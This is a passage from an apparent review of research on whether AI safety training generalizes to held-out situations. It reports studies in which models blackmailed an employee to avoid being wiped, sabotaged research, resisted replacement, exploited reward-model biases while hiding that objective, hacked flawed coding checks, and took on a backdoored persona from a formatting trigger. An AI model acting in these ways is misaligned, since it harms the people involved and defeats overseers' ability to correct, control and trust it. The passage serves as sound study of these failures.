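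They then taught the helpful-only model to refuse harmful requests, using four "constitutions", or written sets of principles. Three came from ethical theories: consequentialism, which judges actions by their results; deontology, which judges them by duties and prohibitions; and virtue ethics, which judges them by what a person of good character would do. The fourth required the model to be subordinate to humans. For each harmful request in the training set, a larger model used one constitution to criticize and rewrite the helpful-only model's answer.

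Every model trained on 1,000 examples, 500 of which were ordinary helpful answers. For the "broad" models, the other 500 were safety examples covering all the usual categories of harm. For the "narrow" models, all 500 safety examples came from one category, either harassment or illegal activity.

The researchers paired each narrow category with a distant one for testing. They tested the harassment models on chemical and biological harm, and the illegal-activity models on misinformation. To find overlaps, they had two language models judge 700 candidate training requests for each pair. The researchers removed two harassment requests that the judges flagged as involving chemical or biological content. The judges flagged no illegal-activity requests as misinformation.

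The broad models make it possible to calculate how much of the gain from full coverage a narrow model recovered:

share recovered = (H₀ − H_narrow) / (H₀ − H_broad)

Here H is the percentage of requests in the held-out category that a model answers harmfully, and H₀ is that percentage for the helpful-only model. For chemical and biological harm, H₀ was 97.6%, and H was 7.6% for the broad deontological model and 36.7% for the narrow one. These are reductions of 90.0 and 60.9 percentage points, so the share recovered was 60.9/90.0, or 68%. The table gives the results for all four constitutions, calculated from the harm rates that Del Pinal and colleagues report.

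| Constitution | Chemical and biological harm: broad → narrow | Share recovered | Misinformation: broad → narrow | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 8.6% → 44.3% | 60% | 4.1% → 13.3% | 89% |
| Deontology | 7.6% → 36.7% | 68% | 3.0% → 15.2% | 86% |
| Consequentialism | 13.8% → 31.9% | 78% | 5.2% → 24.4% | 78% |
| Subordinate | 10.5% → 44.3% | 61% | 24.1% → 28.9% | 93% |

These are large shares for 500 examples from a single category, but the narrow models were much less safe than the broad models. The harassment models answered between about a third and almost half of the chemical and biological requests harmfully, in most cases at least three times as often as the broad models. The share recovered can also be high because the broad model did poorly. For misinformation, the subordinate constitution has the highest share recovered but also the highest harm rates, with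 both broad and narrow training.

The results depended strongly on the training category. The models trained on illegal activity gave harmful answers to only 5% to 14% of the chemical and biological requests, about as few as the broad models. The researchers had not screened the illegal-activity examples for chemical and biological content, so some may have leaked into the training data. The two categories may also be more closely related. For example, one request that the researchers file under chemical and biological harm asks where to buy party drugs, which is also a question about illegal activity.

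### What the narrow models may have learned

A model that refuses requests in a new category could be following any of several rules. It might refuse requests that would cause harm, or anything that sounds alarming. Both rules fit training data made up of harmful requests and ordinary ones, and both would lead to refusals on HarmBench. A better test would include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a weed, because only the second rule would lead the model to refuse them.

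As in the OpenAI experiments, the domains were removed only from post-training. Mistral's pretraining text probably contained a lot about why poisons and propaganda are harmful. The helpful-only model's high harm rate shows that it didn't act on this knowledge, but it may still have had it. The 500 examples may have taught it when to use what it already knew.

Del Pinal and colleagues mainly asked whether the constitution that works best with broad training also works best with narrow training. With broad training, virtue ethics had the lowest overall harm rate at 4.4%, followed by deontology at 6.3%, consequentialism at 7.8% and the subordinate constitution at 15.8%. After training on harassment alone, consequentialism had the lowest rate at 18.5%, followed by virtue ethics at 22.0% and deontology at 22.8%. On misinformation, the three ethical theories did about equally well with broad training,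 but consequentialism did worse than the other two after training on illegal activity alone.

The researchers conclude that developers should measure how well a set of principles works in new situations as well as familiar ones. That is sensible advice, but the rankings are weak evidence. Consequentialism did best on one held-out category but worse than two rivals on the other. The significance tests also treat five answers to the same request as independent. If each of the 240 requests counted once, the difference between 18.5% and 22.0% would not be significant under the same kind of test. Repeating the training several times for each constitution would help settle the ranking.

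They also asked the models whether they would endorse 360 statements about ethics. After training on harassment alone, the consequentialist model endorsed 84% of the positions typical of utilitarianism (a form of consequentialism) and 32% of those typical of deontology. The deontological model endorsed 35% of the utilitarian positions and 96% of the deontological ones. A general tendency to be harmless can't explain this difference, so the models learned something specific from each constitution.

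It is less clear that they generalized, because the rewritten answers often stated the theory outright. One deontological answer about ruining a coworker's reputation explains that whether an action is right depends on conforming to moral norms, not on beneficial outcomes. A test statement about duties that hold "regardless of the consequences" nearly paraphrases this. The training included no questionnaires, but it did contain direct evidence about many of the opinions that the questionnaire measured.

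### Testing whether a model follows the limit it is given

Refusal is a crude measure of a disposition because a cautious model can score well without understanding what makes a request harmful. Shen (*Shortcuts and Boundaries*, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks that a model should complete, but only within stated limits. In one task, the model must finish a set of computing jobs and may send a limited number of requests to an outside service. It can exceed the limit, and doing so gets more work done and earns a higher reward.

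Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, in two ways. The first rewarded only the work. The second subtracted a penalty for any violation:

reward = R − λI

where R is the reward for the work, I is 1 if the model broke a limit at any point and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty, which Shen set to 1. The penalty makes obedience the best strategy if λ is larger than the advantage of cheating. If the best obedient attempt earned 0.7 and the best cheating attempt earned 1.0, for example, any penalty above 0.3 would be enough.

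Each task had a second version that allowed the model more requests but was otherwise identical. Comparing the two versions shows whether a model follows its instructions or has just learned to send few requests.

| | Starting model | Trained on work alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small allowance: finished without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Large allowance: lawfully used more than the small one | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |

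The model trained with the penalty usually stayed within the small allowance and usually used the large one, so its behavior depended on the relevant feature, the permission. The starting model already obeyed the small allowance in most attempts, so the penalty strengthened an existing tendency.

Shen then changed how the instructions expressed the permission. The model trained with the penalty committed fewer profitable violations across different wordings and allowance sizes. In a more informative test, each account had its own allowance, whereas training had used only a single total. The training data fit both "keep the total under the limit" and "stay within whatever the instructions permit". Only the second rule requires a model to stop using one account while the total is still below the limit. In this test, the model trained with the penalty committed fewer profitable violations than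 either the starting model or the one trained on work alone, which is good evidence that it had learned something closer to the second rule.

The tests furthest from training in the study use a different kind of task. Shen trained one pair of models only on repairing software and publishing valid test reports, then tested them on dividing a budget between periods. The model trained on work alone committed profitable violations in 28 of 62 attempts, and the model trained with the penalty did so in 17 of 62. When the allowance was larger, the model trained with the penalty also got more work done.

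Another pair trained only on tasks with limited resources. It was tested on publishing a product whose owner might change the rules partway through, invalidating an earlier report or approval. With the penalty, the share of attempts completed without a violation rose from 53.1% to 89.1%. In a version where receiving the approval itself created new duties, the share rose from 27.1% to 62.5%. The gain was only 10.9 percentage points when the owner also withdrew permission to use an outside supplier and later granted a different one.

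These gains are relative to a model trained on work alone, and that training can do harm. In the first experiment, it raised the rate of violations under the small allowance from 27.1% to 75.0%. Part of the gap on new tasks may therefore come from bad habits the comparison model picked up, rather than good habits the other model learned from the penalty. Comparing both models with the starting model would distinguish the two effects, as Shen did for the separate account limits.

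The tasks are also more alike than their subjects suggest. In all of them, the instructions state the limits, and the model uses similar tools in a simulated environment. The model has to learn to obey an explicit limit when breaking it would be advantageous. Recognizing an unstated obligation, such as the need to report a serious mistake, is harder. The comparison also lacks a model trained on the publishing tasks, so there is no way to calculate what share of the gain from full coverage transferred.

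### Uneven safety in finished models

Experiments with held-out domains are still rare, so researchers might look for the same information in already released models. If a model reliably refuses harmful requests in some categories but not in others, its training may have lacked the others.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent set of such measurements. It covers 46 safety, security and privacy tests run on 121 language models, and compares each model's scores across the categories within a test. The average gap between a model's best and worst categories was 16.8 points in tests of whether models recognize and avoid harmful content, and 47.0 points in tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On one test, Grok 3 scored above 90 in two safety categories and below 70 in three others.

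Deniz and colleagues call this "behavioral overfitting". They argue that safety training teaches models to refuse familiar kinds of request without teaching them to understand risk. That is a form of interpolation, and many models may well do it. But the researchers had no access to the models' training data, and the uneven scores could have several other causes.

Some categories of harm are harder to recognize than others. A request for a bomb recipe is more obviously harmful than a misleading but partly true claim about an election, so a model with one consistent rule would still make more mistakes on the second. Categories can also differ for reasons unrelated to safety training. For example, a weak model may fail to comply with a harmful request written in a cipher because it can't read the cipher. And because the researchers left the providers' content filters on, some scores may reflect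 a filter rather than the model.

Chance also contributes to the gap, since the gap compares the highest score with the lowest. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of five categories, and a test contains 100 requests per category. Each score then has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the highest and lowest scores will differ by about 7 points on average.

The experiments by Del Pinal and colleagues, in which the training data are known, show that the inference can be misleading. The broad subordinate model trained on every main category of harm, yet its harm rates ranged from 8.9% to 24.1%, a gap of 15.2 points that is almost as large as the 16.8 points in the survey. Models also did not always do best on the category they had trained on. For example, the virtue-ethics model trained on illegal activity gave harmful answers to 7.2% of illegal-activity requests but to none of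 the harassment requests.

Similar scores across all categories would be equally hard to interpret, because a model that only interpolates could achieve them if its developer had trained it on every category in the test. Surveys of finished models are most useful for choosing what to hold out. A category where many models do badly is a good candidate for an experiment that trains one model with it and another without it.

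## Training on one kind of material and testing on another

Holding out a domain usually leaves the test looking much like the training. In the experiments with ethical constitutions, for example, users made harmful requests in both, and only the kind of harm was new. An experimenter can also hold out everything that resembles the test, including its format and the role the model plays in it, so that the model has no similar training examples to copy.

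Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first created a gap like this by accident. Nearly all the training against harmful behavior for its Claude 4 models, released in 2025, consisted of conversations with a user. Anthropic then tested the models as agents, which use tools such as email to carry out tasks. In one fictional test, Claude read a company's email and learned that an employee named Kyle was about to wipe Claude and was having an affair. Claude sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle canceled the wipe.

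Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations: Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded such behavior by mistake, training for other skills might have generalized badly, or the safety training might not have covered situations like this one. They favor the third. In their view, Claude mistook the test for the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories tend to do.

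In one of their tests, the model has a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had another name than when it was called Claude. The AI's name has no bearing on whether sabotage is acceptable, so the model's good behavior depended partly on an irrelevant feature.

### Demonstrations with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues measured misbehavior as an average over three tests, which give the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They call the tests honeypots because each one gives the model a goal and a tempting but unethical way to reach it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time. Its pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it could not have read about that test during pretraining.

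The researchers first trained on the same class of situations as the tests instead of holding it out. They had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas with the same structure as the tests, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave. The rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%.

For the next version, they gave the model that wrote the responses extra instructions, such as to oppose deception, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They again kept only the responses in which the model refused the bait. They deleted the instructions before training, so Sonnet 4 was trained only on the responses. The model's actions were equally good in both datasets, but it explained the ethical reasons for them more often in the second. Training on the best version reduced misbehavior to about 3%. The results were similar when every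 dataset had 8,000 examples, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

The 15% is surprising whether models learn rules or interpolate, because either kind of learner should do well after training on thousands of similar examples. The weaker responses may have taught the model something besides refusing. In one published excerpt, an AI that assesses damaged boats argues at length that a rival system is unsafe, then briefly declines to sabotage it. That response contains a good case for sabotage and very little against it.

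### Giving advice instead of acting

The most effective dataset consisted of conversations in which the model advised a user who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The dataset contained no honeypots. The model had no tools to act with, and nobody threatened to shut it down.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehavior on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
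| None | | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, refusal only | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas with better reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data therefore worked as well as about 28 times as much data resembling the test. As with "hedgehog" in COGS, only the role is new, because the test has the model face the dilemma instead of the user, who always faced it in training.

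The gap between training and test is narrower than the difference in format suggests, because training covered the principles needed to resolve the test dilemma, even though it never put the model itself in that dilemma. To generate the conversations, the researchers described the problem they were worried about, a model that takes extreme action to advance its own interests. They then asked Claude for relevant principles from its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. In one conversation, which they picked at random to publish, an engineer asks whether a power grid's automated defenses should be allowed to do more without human approval. Claude's answer stresses human oversight, which is also at stake when Kyle decides to wipe an AI.

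However, the topic alone can't explain the result, because the benefit depended on what the answers contained. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without this step, training on the conversations reduced misbehavior only to 19%. Skipping an earlier step, which improved the users' questions, gave a rate of 2%, within the margin of error of the full method.

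### The audits that neither dataset resembled

Honeypot scores fairly measure generalization from the advice data but not from the test-like data. For a fairer comparison, Kutasov and colleagues used an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehavior. Training on the test-like data had nearly eliminated misbehavior on the honeypots but did not reduce it on this assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score.

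A developer who looked only at the honeypots would have judged training on 85 million tokens of test-like data a complete success. Worse, after that training, a low honeypot score would no longer be much evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues give the real example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the test-like dilemmas. Its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with Sonnet 4.

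Changing the format of training also had an effect. For reinforcement learning, the researchers took ordinary chats in which a user makes a harmful request, then added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the model. The tools were irrelevant to the request, and the user's words stayed the same, yet scores on the honeypots improved somewhat faster than with the plain chats. The researchers rightly present this as a benefit of diverse training. It also suggests that what the model learned from the plain chats was partly tied to their format, because irrelevant tools should not affect a model that has learned a rule about harm.

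### Stories and documents about good behavior

The training data can differ even more from the test. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text with no demonstrations by an assistant, such as stories about well-behaved AIs and documents discussing Claude's constitution. None of the stories specifically concerned blackmail or the other honeypots. In the first experiment, 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misbehavior. A larger collection of documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, which is still far higher than the rate after training on the advice data in the separate experiment with Sonnet 4.

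The researchers took several versions of a small Claude model, some trained on the documents and one not, and gave them all the same reinforcement learning against harmful behavior. The models trained on the documents continued to do better than the one that was not.

A model might learn to recite a constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues report weak evidence against this. Models that recalled more facts about the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less, but the models had read different amounts of text, and reading more could improve recall and behavior separately. In support of the concern, they also report that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. This difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

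### Identical fine-tuning, different values

Documents may change what a model learns from later examples, and so change how it behaves in situations the documents never mention. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* using preferences about cheese. Their fine-tuning data consisted of chats in which an assistant states preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences fit several rules, since the assistant might like affordable things, things associated with America, or just those cheeses.

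The researchers wrote two specifications, documents that describe how a model should behave. One attributed the cheese preferences to valuing affordability and the other to attachment to America. They midtrained one copy of the pretrained model Llama 3.1 8B on texts discussing the first specification and another copy on texts discussing the second. Then they fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

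The training examples were all about cheese, and the tests covered other subjects. The first model consistently preferred the more affordable option in areas such as art, transportation and fashion. The second model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Each result held across four training runs.

This design handles underdetermination better than most because both models were fine-tuned on the same data, so any difference between them must come from the documents. The documents explicitly stated the reason for the preferences, while the extra statements in Qin and colleagues' grammar experiment only made one rule more natural.

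The success is therefore not evidence that a model could work out a general value from the cheese chats alone. To check whether the chats added anything to what the documents had taught, Li and colleagues fine-tuned midtrained models on general instructions without the cheese chats. These models showed the values less strongly. The chats contain no information about art or fashion, but they could add evidence that the assistant acts on the value described in the documents.

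### From single answers to an email agent

Li and colleagues then used the same method on self-preservation, a disposition that matters for safety. They wrote a specification about it, midtrained two Qwen models on 41 million tokens of text about the specification, and fine-tuned them on conversations with a single question and answer. In the test, the model acts as a company's email agent. It discovers that the company may replace it and has a chance to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking company data or endangering an employee.

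| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The figures are the share of tests in which the model misbehaved. Documents alone and conversations alone both did much worse than the combination.

The documents mattered less when there were enough conversations. The researchers varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen3-32B, training on 80,000 conversations with written reasoning brought misbehavior close to zero with or without the documents. Misbehavior could hardly fall any further, so only a harder test could show whether the documents still helped. When misbehavior was not yet near zero, midtraining on the documents produced similar scores with 10 to 60 times fewer conversations, depending on the model and the type of conversation.

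As with the advice data, training covered the principle but not the situation. The specification explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why good ends may not justify harmful means, and it draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The email test tempts a model to act on that fear and to use good ends to justify harm. To find out whether a model can extend more general values to its own replacement, an experimenter would have to delete the passages on self-preservation from the specification and generate new documents from the rest.

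Li and colleagues also compared three specifications built on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added explanations of the values behind them, and the third instead added more detailed subrules, making it as long as the second. Both additions reduced misbehavior in the email tests, but the explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting their own safety rules to justify a harmful act. On Qwen2.5-32B, this happened 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. This fits the finding with Claude that training on reasons generalizes better than training on correct actions alone.

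### Removing text about AI from pretraining

These experiments all start with a model already trained on a great deal of text about AI, including science fiction in which AIs turn on people, and then train it on more text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, controlled the earlier training text as well. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using about 20,000 GPU hours for each model.

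One model's pretraining data was filtered with a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI. The filter caught about 9% of the data, which was replaced with repeats of other text. Two more models were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and film plots. AIs in high-stakes situations behave well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

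Each test question describes a dilemma and offers the AI two actions, one of which is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the AI's developers intend. The researchers had Claude write 2,671 questions from articles and similar sources, and generated thousands of synthetic documents about each situation. The held-out class is another 1,503 questions drawn from a textbook on AI safety, for which they generated no documents.

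| Pretraining text | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples cut misaligned answers by 80% on questions that had matching documents and by 85% on questions that did not, so the benefit carried over. But the two sets of questions were similar, since the same model wrote both in the same format and on many of the same themes.

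The effect of the bad examples did not carry over at all. Even the increase on the article questions is hard to interpret, because random guessing between two actions would score 50%. A score of 51% may reflect a learned prediction that AIs behave badly half the time, or no learned prediction about what AIs do.

Filtering comes closest here to removing a class from all of training. A model that had read very little about AI chose the misaligned action less often than one that had read the usual amount, presumably by drawing on text about how people behave. This supports the worry that stories of rogue AIs make real AIs behave worse. However, adding good examples worked much better than removing text. Tice and colleagues point out that their good examples often show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, and a model that has read nothing about such choices has no such examples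 to learn from.

All the models then went through the same post-training, which included 150,000 safety examples, mostly about misuse by users. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The timing of the documents mattered little. A model trained on 500 million tokens of them at the end of pretraining gave 15.2% misaligned answers after post-training, compared with 13.2% for one trained on about ten times as many tokens throughout pretraining.

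These results come from single runs, because repeating them would have been too expensive. The models were also too weak to work as agents, so the researchers could measure only which action a model chose from a list.

### OpenAI's test of the method

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* addressed the question that experiments on those small models could not settle. The researchers used a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good behavior by AIs (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about bad behavior. They trained a third copy on neither set. They then trained all three to reason, using reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar problems, with no safety training.

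On the two-choice questions, the model with good examples did best and the one with bad examples did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

On tests less similar to the training documents, the models no longer ranked in the same order. The models with good and bad examples scored about the same on five of seven chat tests. The model with good examples did better on a blackmail scenario, while the model with bad examples did better on a benchmark of difficult situations affecting human well-being. The agent tests included opportunities to break rules secretly, along with the impossible coding tasks on which OpenAI's health-only training had greatly reduced cheating. On average, the three models did not differ significantly on the agent tests.

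On every chat test, the model with good examples and the model with bad examples each did at least as well as the one with no extra documents. The model with bad examples was an especially useful control, because someone who compared only the other two might have concluded that good examples improve behavior in general. OpenAI suggests that reading about the subject, whatever the AIs in the documents did, may have made alignment more salient to the models. Similarly, Tice and colleagues had found that after post-training, their model with bad examples gave fewer misaligned answers than the unfiltered one.

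Training on stories about well-behaved AIs helped Claude, and the same control would be useful there. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories are necessary. Training another model on the same stories with the AIs' choices reversed would show whether the good behavior matters.

### Why the studies may disagree

The two studies of AI text conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found an effect in the same direction on the two-choice questions, the only place where both measured it. Tice and colleagues ran no agent tests, so their results don't contradict OpenAI's on those. But the effect was much smaller in OpenAI's models, and several differences between the studies could explain that.

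| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | about the size of o4-mini |
| Synthetic text | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 500 million late | 340 million tokens, late |
| Mixed with ordinary text | yes | no |
| Later training | example conversations and preferences, some about safety | reasoning, with no safety training |

The amount of text alone is an unlikely explanation, since Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from 500 million tokens added late. OpenAI's models also started out giving more aligned answers, which left less room for improvement.

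Later training probably matters more. On every chat test except blackmail, OpenAI's models improved during reinforcement learning, even though it did not target safety. This improvement outweighed the differences the documents had made. In the experiments with Claude, the benefit of the documents survived reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behavior and so pushed in the same direction as the documents.

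The work on specifications suggests another reason, since Li and colleagues found that documents did little for agents unless examples of the desired behavior followed. OpenAI left out safety training to measure the documents' effect separately. That makes the result easier to interpret, but the documents may not work well alone. Repeating the agent tests after giving OpenAI's three models identical training in good behavior would show whether the documents change what a model learns from that training.

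The documents also differed in content. OpenAI's describe various AIs that make a good or bad choice. Anthropic's describe Claude's character and explain the reasons for its behavior, and the model trained on them later plays that character. Since Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under other names, a model may well learn less about its own conduct from stories about AIs in general. No experiment has yet varied only this feature while keeping the model and later training the same.

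### How often alignment training generalizes

Some recent training methods have carried over well to new tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents tuned these methods on several safety benchmarks at once, and the best methods also reduced misbehavior in multi-turn audits and on a benchmark not used for tuning. This is encouraging because the test-like training of Claude had failed its audits. But each method targeted a problem that researchers had already defined and measured, so a new benchmark for that problem differs less from the training than an unforeseen kind of misbehavior would.

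Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, gave a less hopeful assessment in December 2026, seven months after the company's results on teaching Claude reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes on the team's behalf that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

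This is a general judgment in a post about research priorities, so it carries less weight than a controlled comparison. But it comes from people who investigate failures in current models, while most of the experiments above used models from 2025 or earlier. Lindsey says the team changed its priorities partly because Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents show that safety training left serious gaps, though not necessarily because it generalized poorly, since other parts of training may have rewarded the same behavior.

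The judgment is compatible with the audits, in which test-like training failed. Kutasov and colleagues had also said that their tests could not rule out harmful behavior in other situations.

Lindsey also says generalization is harder to study now that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When the model trained on advice found out about Kyle's affair, it wrote out its options and rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles, which was part of the evidence that the training had worked. If a newer model rejected blackmail without writing down its reasons, a researcher would have to look for them in its internal activity, which is one of the methods Lindsey's team is now developing.

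## Held-out cases of deliberately trained misbehavior

Claude had gone through a great deal of training before any of the blackmail experiments, and nobody could list every example that might have taught it to behave well. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by teaching a model a fault it doesn't already have. They produce the examples themselves, so they know which cases they showed the model and which they withheld. They can also use the starting model as a baseline. If it almost never misbehaves in the withheld cases and the trained model often does, the new training caused the difference. Safety researchers call a model deliberately trained to have a fault a "model organism", by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

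### A hidden objective

Reward models score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. They can give higher scores to answers with features that people don't want, and a language model can learn to supply those features. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and others at Anthropic built a model organism by training a version of Claude Haiku to exploit such biases and hide that it did so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

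They first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as preferences for recipes that contain chocolate and for Python code with variable names in camelCase. They then split 51 of the biases into 46 for training and five for testing, the same number of test biases as in the original experiment. They deleted every training example in which a language model judged that one of the five test biases was or could have been present.

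Direct preference optimization (DPO) taught the model to exploit the other 46 biases. DPO takes two answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Here, the preferred answer was the one that exploited more biases. After this training, the model also exploited the five withheld biases substantially more often, and it continued to do so after a final stage of training that taught it to conceal its objective.

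Withholding these biases is close to a test for a rule because the biases have little in common on the surface, as with putting chocolate in onion soup and renaming a Python variable. A model that only compared new requests with its training examples would be unlikely to exploit a withheld bias, but one that had learned to do whatever reward models score highly could exploit the five biases that appeared only in the documents. As in a fair test of addition, training included the parts, here descriptions of the five biases and examples of exploiting others, but not their combination.

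The result also fits a second rule, to do any odd thing the documents described, because the documents covered the five withheld biases. Sheshadri and colleagues ran another test that can separate the two rules. They gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points. The article attributed the preference either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. Only a model that learned a rule about reward models in particular should respond differently to the two attributions. In the Haiku model, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training, but in Llama it grew only slightly, with largely overlapping error bars. The evidence that Llama learned the intended rule is therefore fairly weak.

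The training method also mattered. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the withheld biases less than before. They suggest that their filter missed some examples in which a withheld bias could have appeared but didn't. For example, if the withheld bias is asking users about their favorite sports team, imitating an answer about cricket that never asks teaches the model not to ask. Elman's network had learned from similar omissions that "boy" was not an object. DPO avoids this problem because the worse answer doesn't ask either, so training on the difference between the two answers doesn't teach the model to avoid asking.

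EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a related test on coding problems, using 26 kinds of exploit that let a program pass a flawed check. After training on some of the exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used the withheld ones more often whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked. The Qwen models had apparently become better at cheating but not more inclined to do it, so a test of what a model is inclined to do should not ask for the behavior.

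### From insecure code to unrelated questions

Marks and others were looking for a particular generalization, while Betley and others found a stranger one by accident and reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 Python tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The held-out class was in effect everything other than code. On unrelated questions, the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice.

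The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on 48 others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original researchers picked the eight questions because those questions produced interesting behavior, but fixed the 48 in advance. The 6% is therefore the better estimate of how broadly the misbehavior generalizes.

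Betley and others also trained two control models. One trained on secure answers to the same requests. The other trained on the same insecure answers, but the users asked for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. The second control shows that the insecure code alone can't explain the effect.

Later work raises doubts about that control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with questions altered to resemble the training data. They asked models trained on code to answer as a Python string, or told them the answer was for a course.

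| Training data | Model | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Misaligned, questions resembling training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | 20% | 65% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chats | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
| Secure code | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | near 0% |

In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the user's complaint was about being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. An experimenter who tested only cases far from the training data would have missed this.

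The effect also varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure and secure code, with two runs of each, and compared them on 240 unfinished sentences. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code continued with "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Only two of the 12 models were significantly worse after insecure code in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. All 12 became worse after training on reckless medical advice, but many of the test sentences concern safety and harm, so that class was not really held out.

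### Ninety answers about one man's life

In late 2025, Betley and others published *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, in which the training examples showed no misbehavior. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes one of the results, in which a model fine-tuned on archaic bird names took on the persona of somebody from the 19th century.

Another experiment trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, which is harmless and true of many people. The questions all shared an unusual formatting instruction, and the training data also included 3,000 ordinary examples without it. The trained model behaved normally and identified itself as ChatGPT unless the prompt included the instruction, in which case it acted like Hitler and became broadly misaligned. In runs by Dubiński and colleagues, it gave its name as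 Hitler 31% of the time when given the instruction, and gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions.

The withheld cases here are the character's other traits. A model could not work out its name, or how to answer a question about gender roles, from a rule about composers. It had to get those answers from what it already knew about the person who fits the 90 answers.

### Models without safety training

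One simple explanation for emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training and exposes the behavior that training had suppressed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Its developers had filtered safety-related questions and refusals out of its post-training data and then rewarded it for answering everything.

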